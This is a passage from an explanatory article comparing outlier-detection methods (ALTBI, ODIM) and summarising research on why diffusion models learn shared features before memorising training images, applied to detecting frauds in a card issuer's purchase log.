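| ALTBI | PR | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| ODIM | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.757 |
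| ODIM | PR | 0.334 | 0.332 | 0.322 |

The gains in AUROC are small, and ODIM did worse on PR, largely because its score on Shuttle fell from 0.949 to 0.302 with TabPFN. The modified ALTBI has the highest average on both measures among the methods compared, but its AUROC is only 0.004 above the 0.762 that Cho and colleagues reported for the unmodified method.

### Two training times in diffusion models

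Separate research on diffusion models has also found that they learn what the data have in common before they learn individual points. Minimising a diffusion model's training loss exactly would produce a kernel density estimate with a bump on every training image, and sampling from it would reproduce those images. In practice, large diffusion models mostly generate new images, and several groups have asked why.

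In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale celebrity faces. At regular points in training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 updates, however many faces were in the training set. The model began copying training images after about 300 updates per image, which is roughly 300,000 updates with 1,000 faces and 3 million with 10,000. A larger training set therefore lengthens the period in which the model generates good new images. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 faces the copying would start before the quality had levelled off.

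Bonnaire and colleagues found the same proportionality when every update used the whole training set, so the delay does not come from the model seeing each image less often.

They explain the two times with a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random weights and whose second layer learns. The training equation is then linear, so they can solve it exactly. Each component of the solution converges in a time inversely proportional to an eigenvalue of a matrix. This eigenvalue has the same role as $s^2$ in the example with the factors 0.9 and 0.999. In large models the eigenvalues fall into two separate groups. The large ones correspond to features shared across the whole distribution, and the small ones to details of individual training points.

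In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) independently found the same proportionality in larger image models and in text-generating models. Their explanation is that each of the $P$ training points makes up $1/P$ of the data, so the component that fits one particular point has an eigenvalue proportional to $1/P$ and takes a time proportional to $P$ to learn.

They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and gave both the same starting noise. Until the models began copying training images, they generated almost identical images. They depended on what the faces had in common and hardly at all on which faces were in the training set, so they had memorised almost nothing in van den Burg and Williams's sense.

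Researchers on diffusion models call this early stage "generalisation" and use "memorisation" for the later stage, when the model fits individual points. Kim and Kim use "memorise" for the early fit to the inliers.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, think these two times largely explain why large diffusion models do not memorise. They are less sure what the models learn before memorisation. In their own runs on subsets of CIFAR-10, the quality of the generated images improved, worsened and improved again, while the training loss was already low. They did not see this pattern on ImageNet. They also tested whether the model was learning coarse features before fine ones, but found no meaningful pattern.

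These experiments used training sets without deliberately added outliers, so applying them to the card issuer's log is an extrapolation. If the same reasoning holds, the log's size should hardly affect when the honest purchases become easy to reconstruct, because their patterns make up the same share of a log of any size. This is consistent with ODIM, which needs barely more updates as the dataset grows.

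The model would start to fit the frauds sooner if they resemble one another. Suppose 1% of the purchases in a log are fraudulent, and the log grows from 1,000 to 1 million rows. If every fraud is different, each one's share of the data falls by a factor of 1,000, and fitting it should take about 1,000 times as many updates. If all the frauds follow one pattern, that pattern's share stays at 1%, and a longer log doesn't delay fitting.

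Frauds of this second kind are the densely packed outliers that *Memorize Early, Then Query* lists among the hard cases. Kim and Kim's data model does not settle whether a tight group of frauds counts as displaced points in a large cluster or as a small cluster of its own, which would make them inliers. Kim and Kim note the reverse risk, that a model may mistake a genuine small cluster for outliers. For the issuer, that cluster might be the few customers who buy an unusual but honest product.
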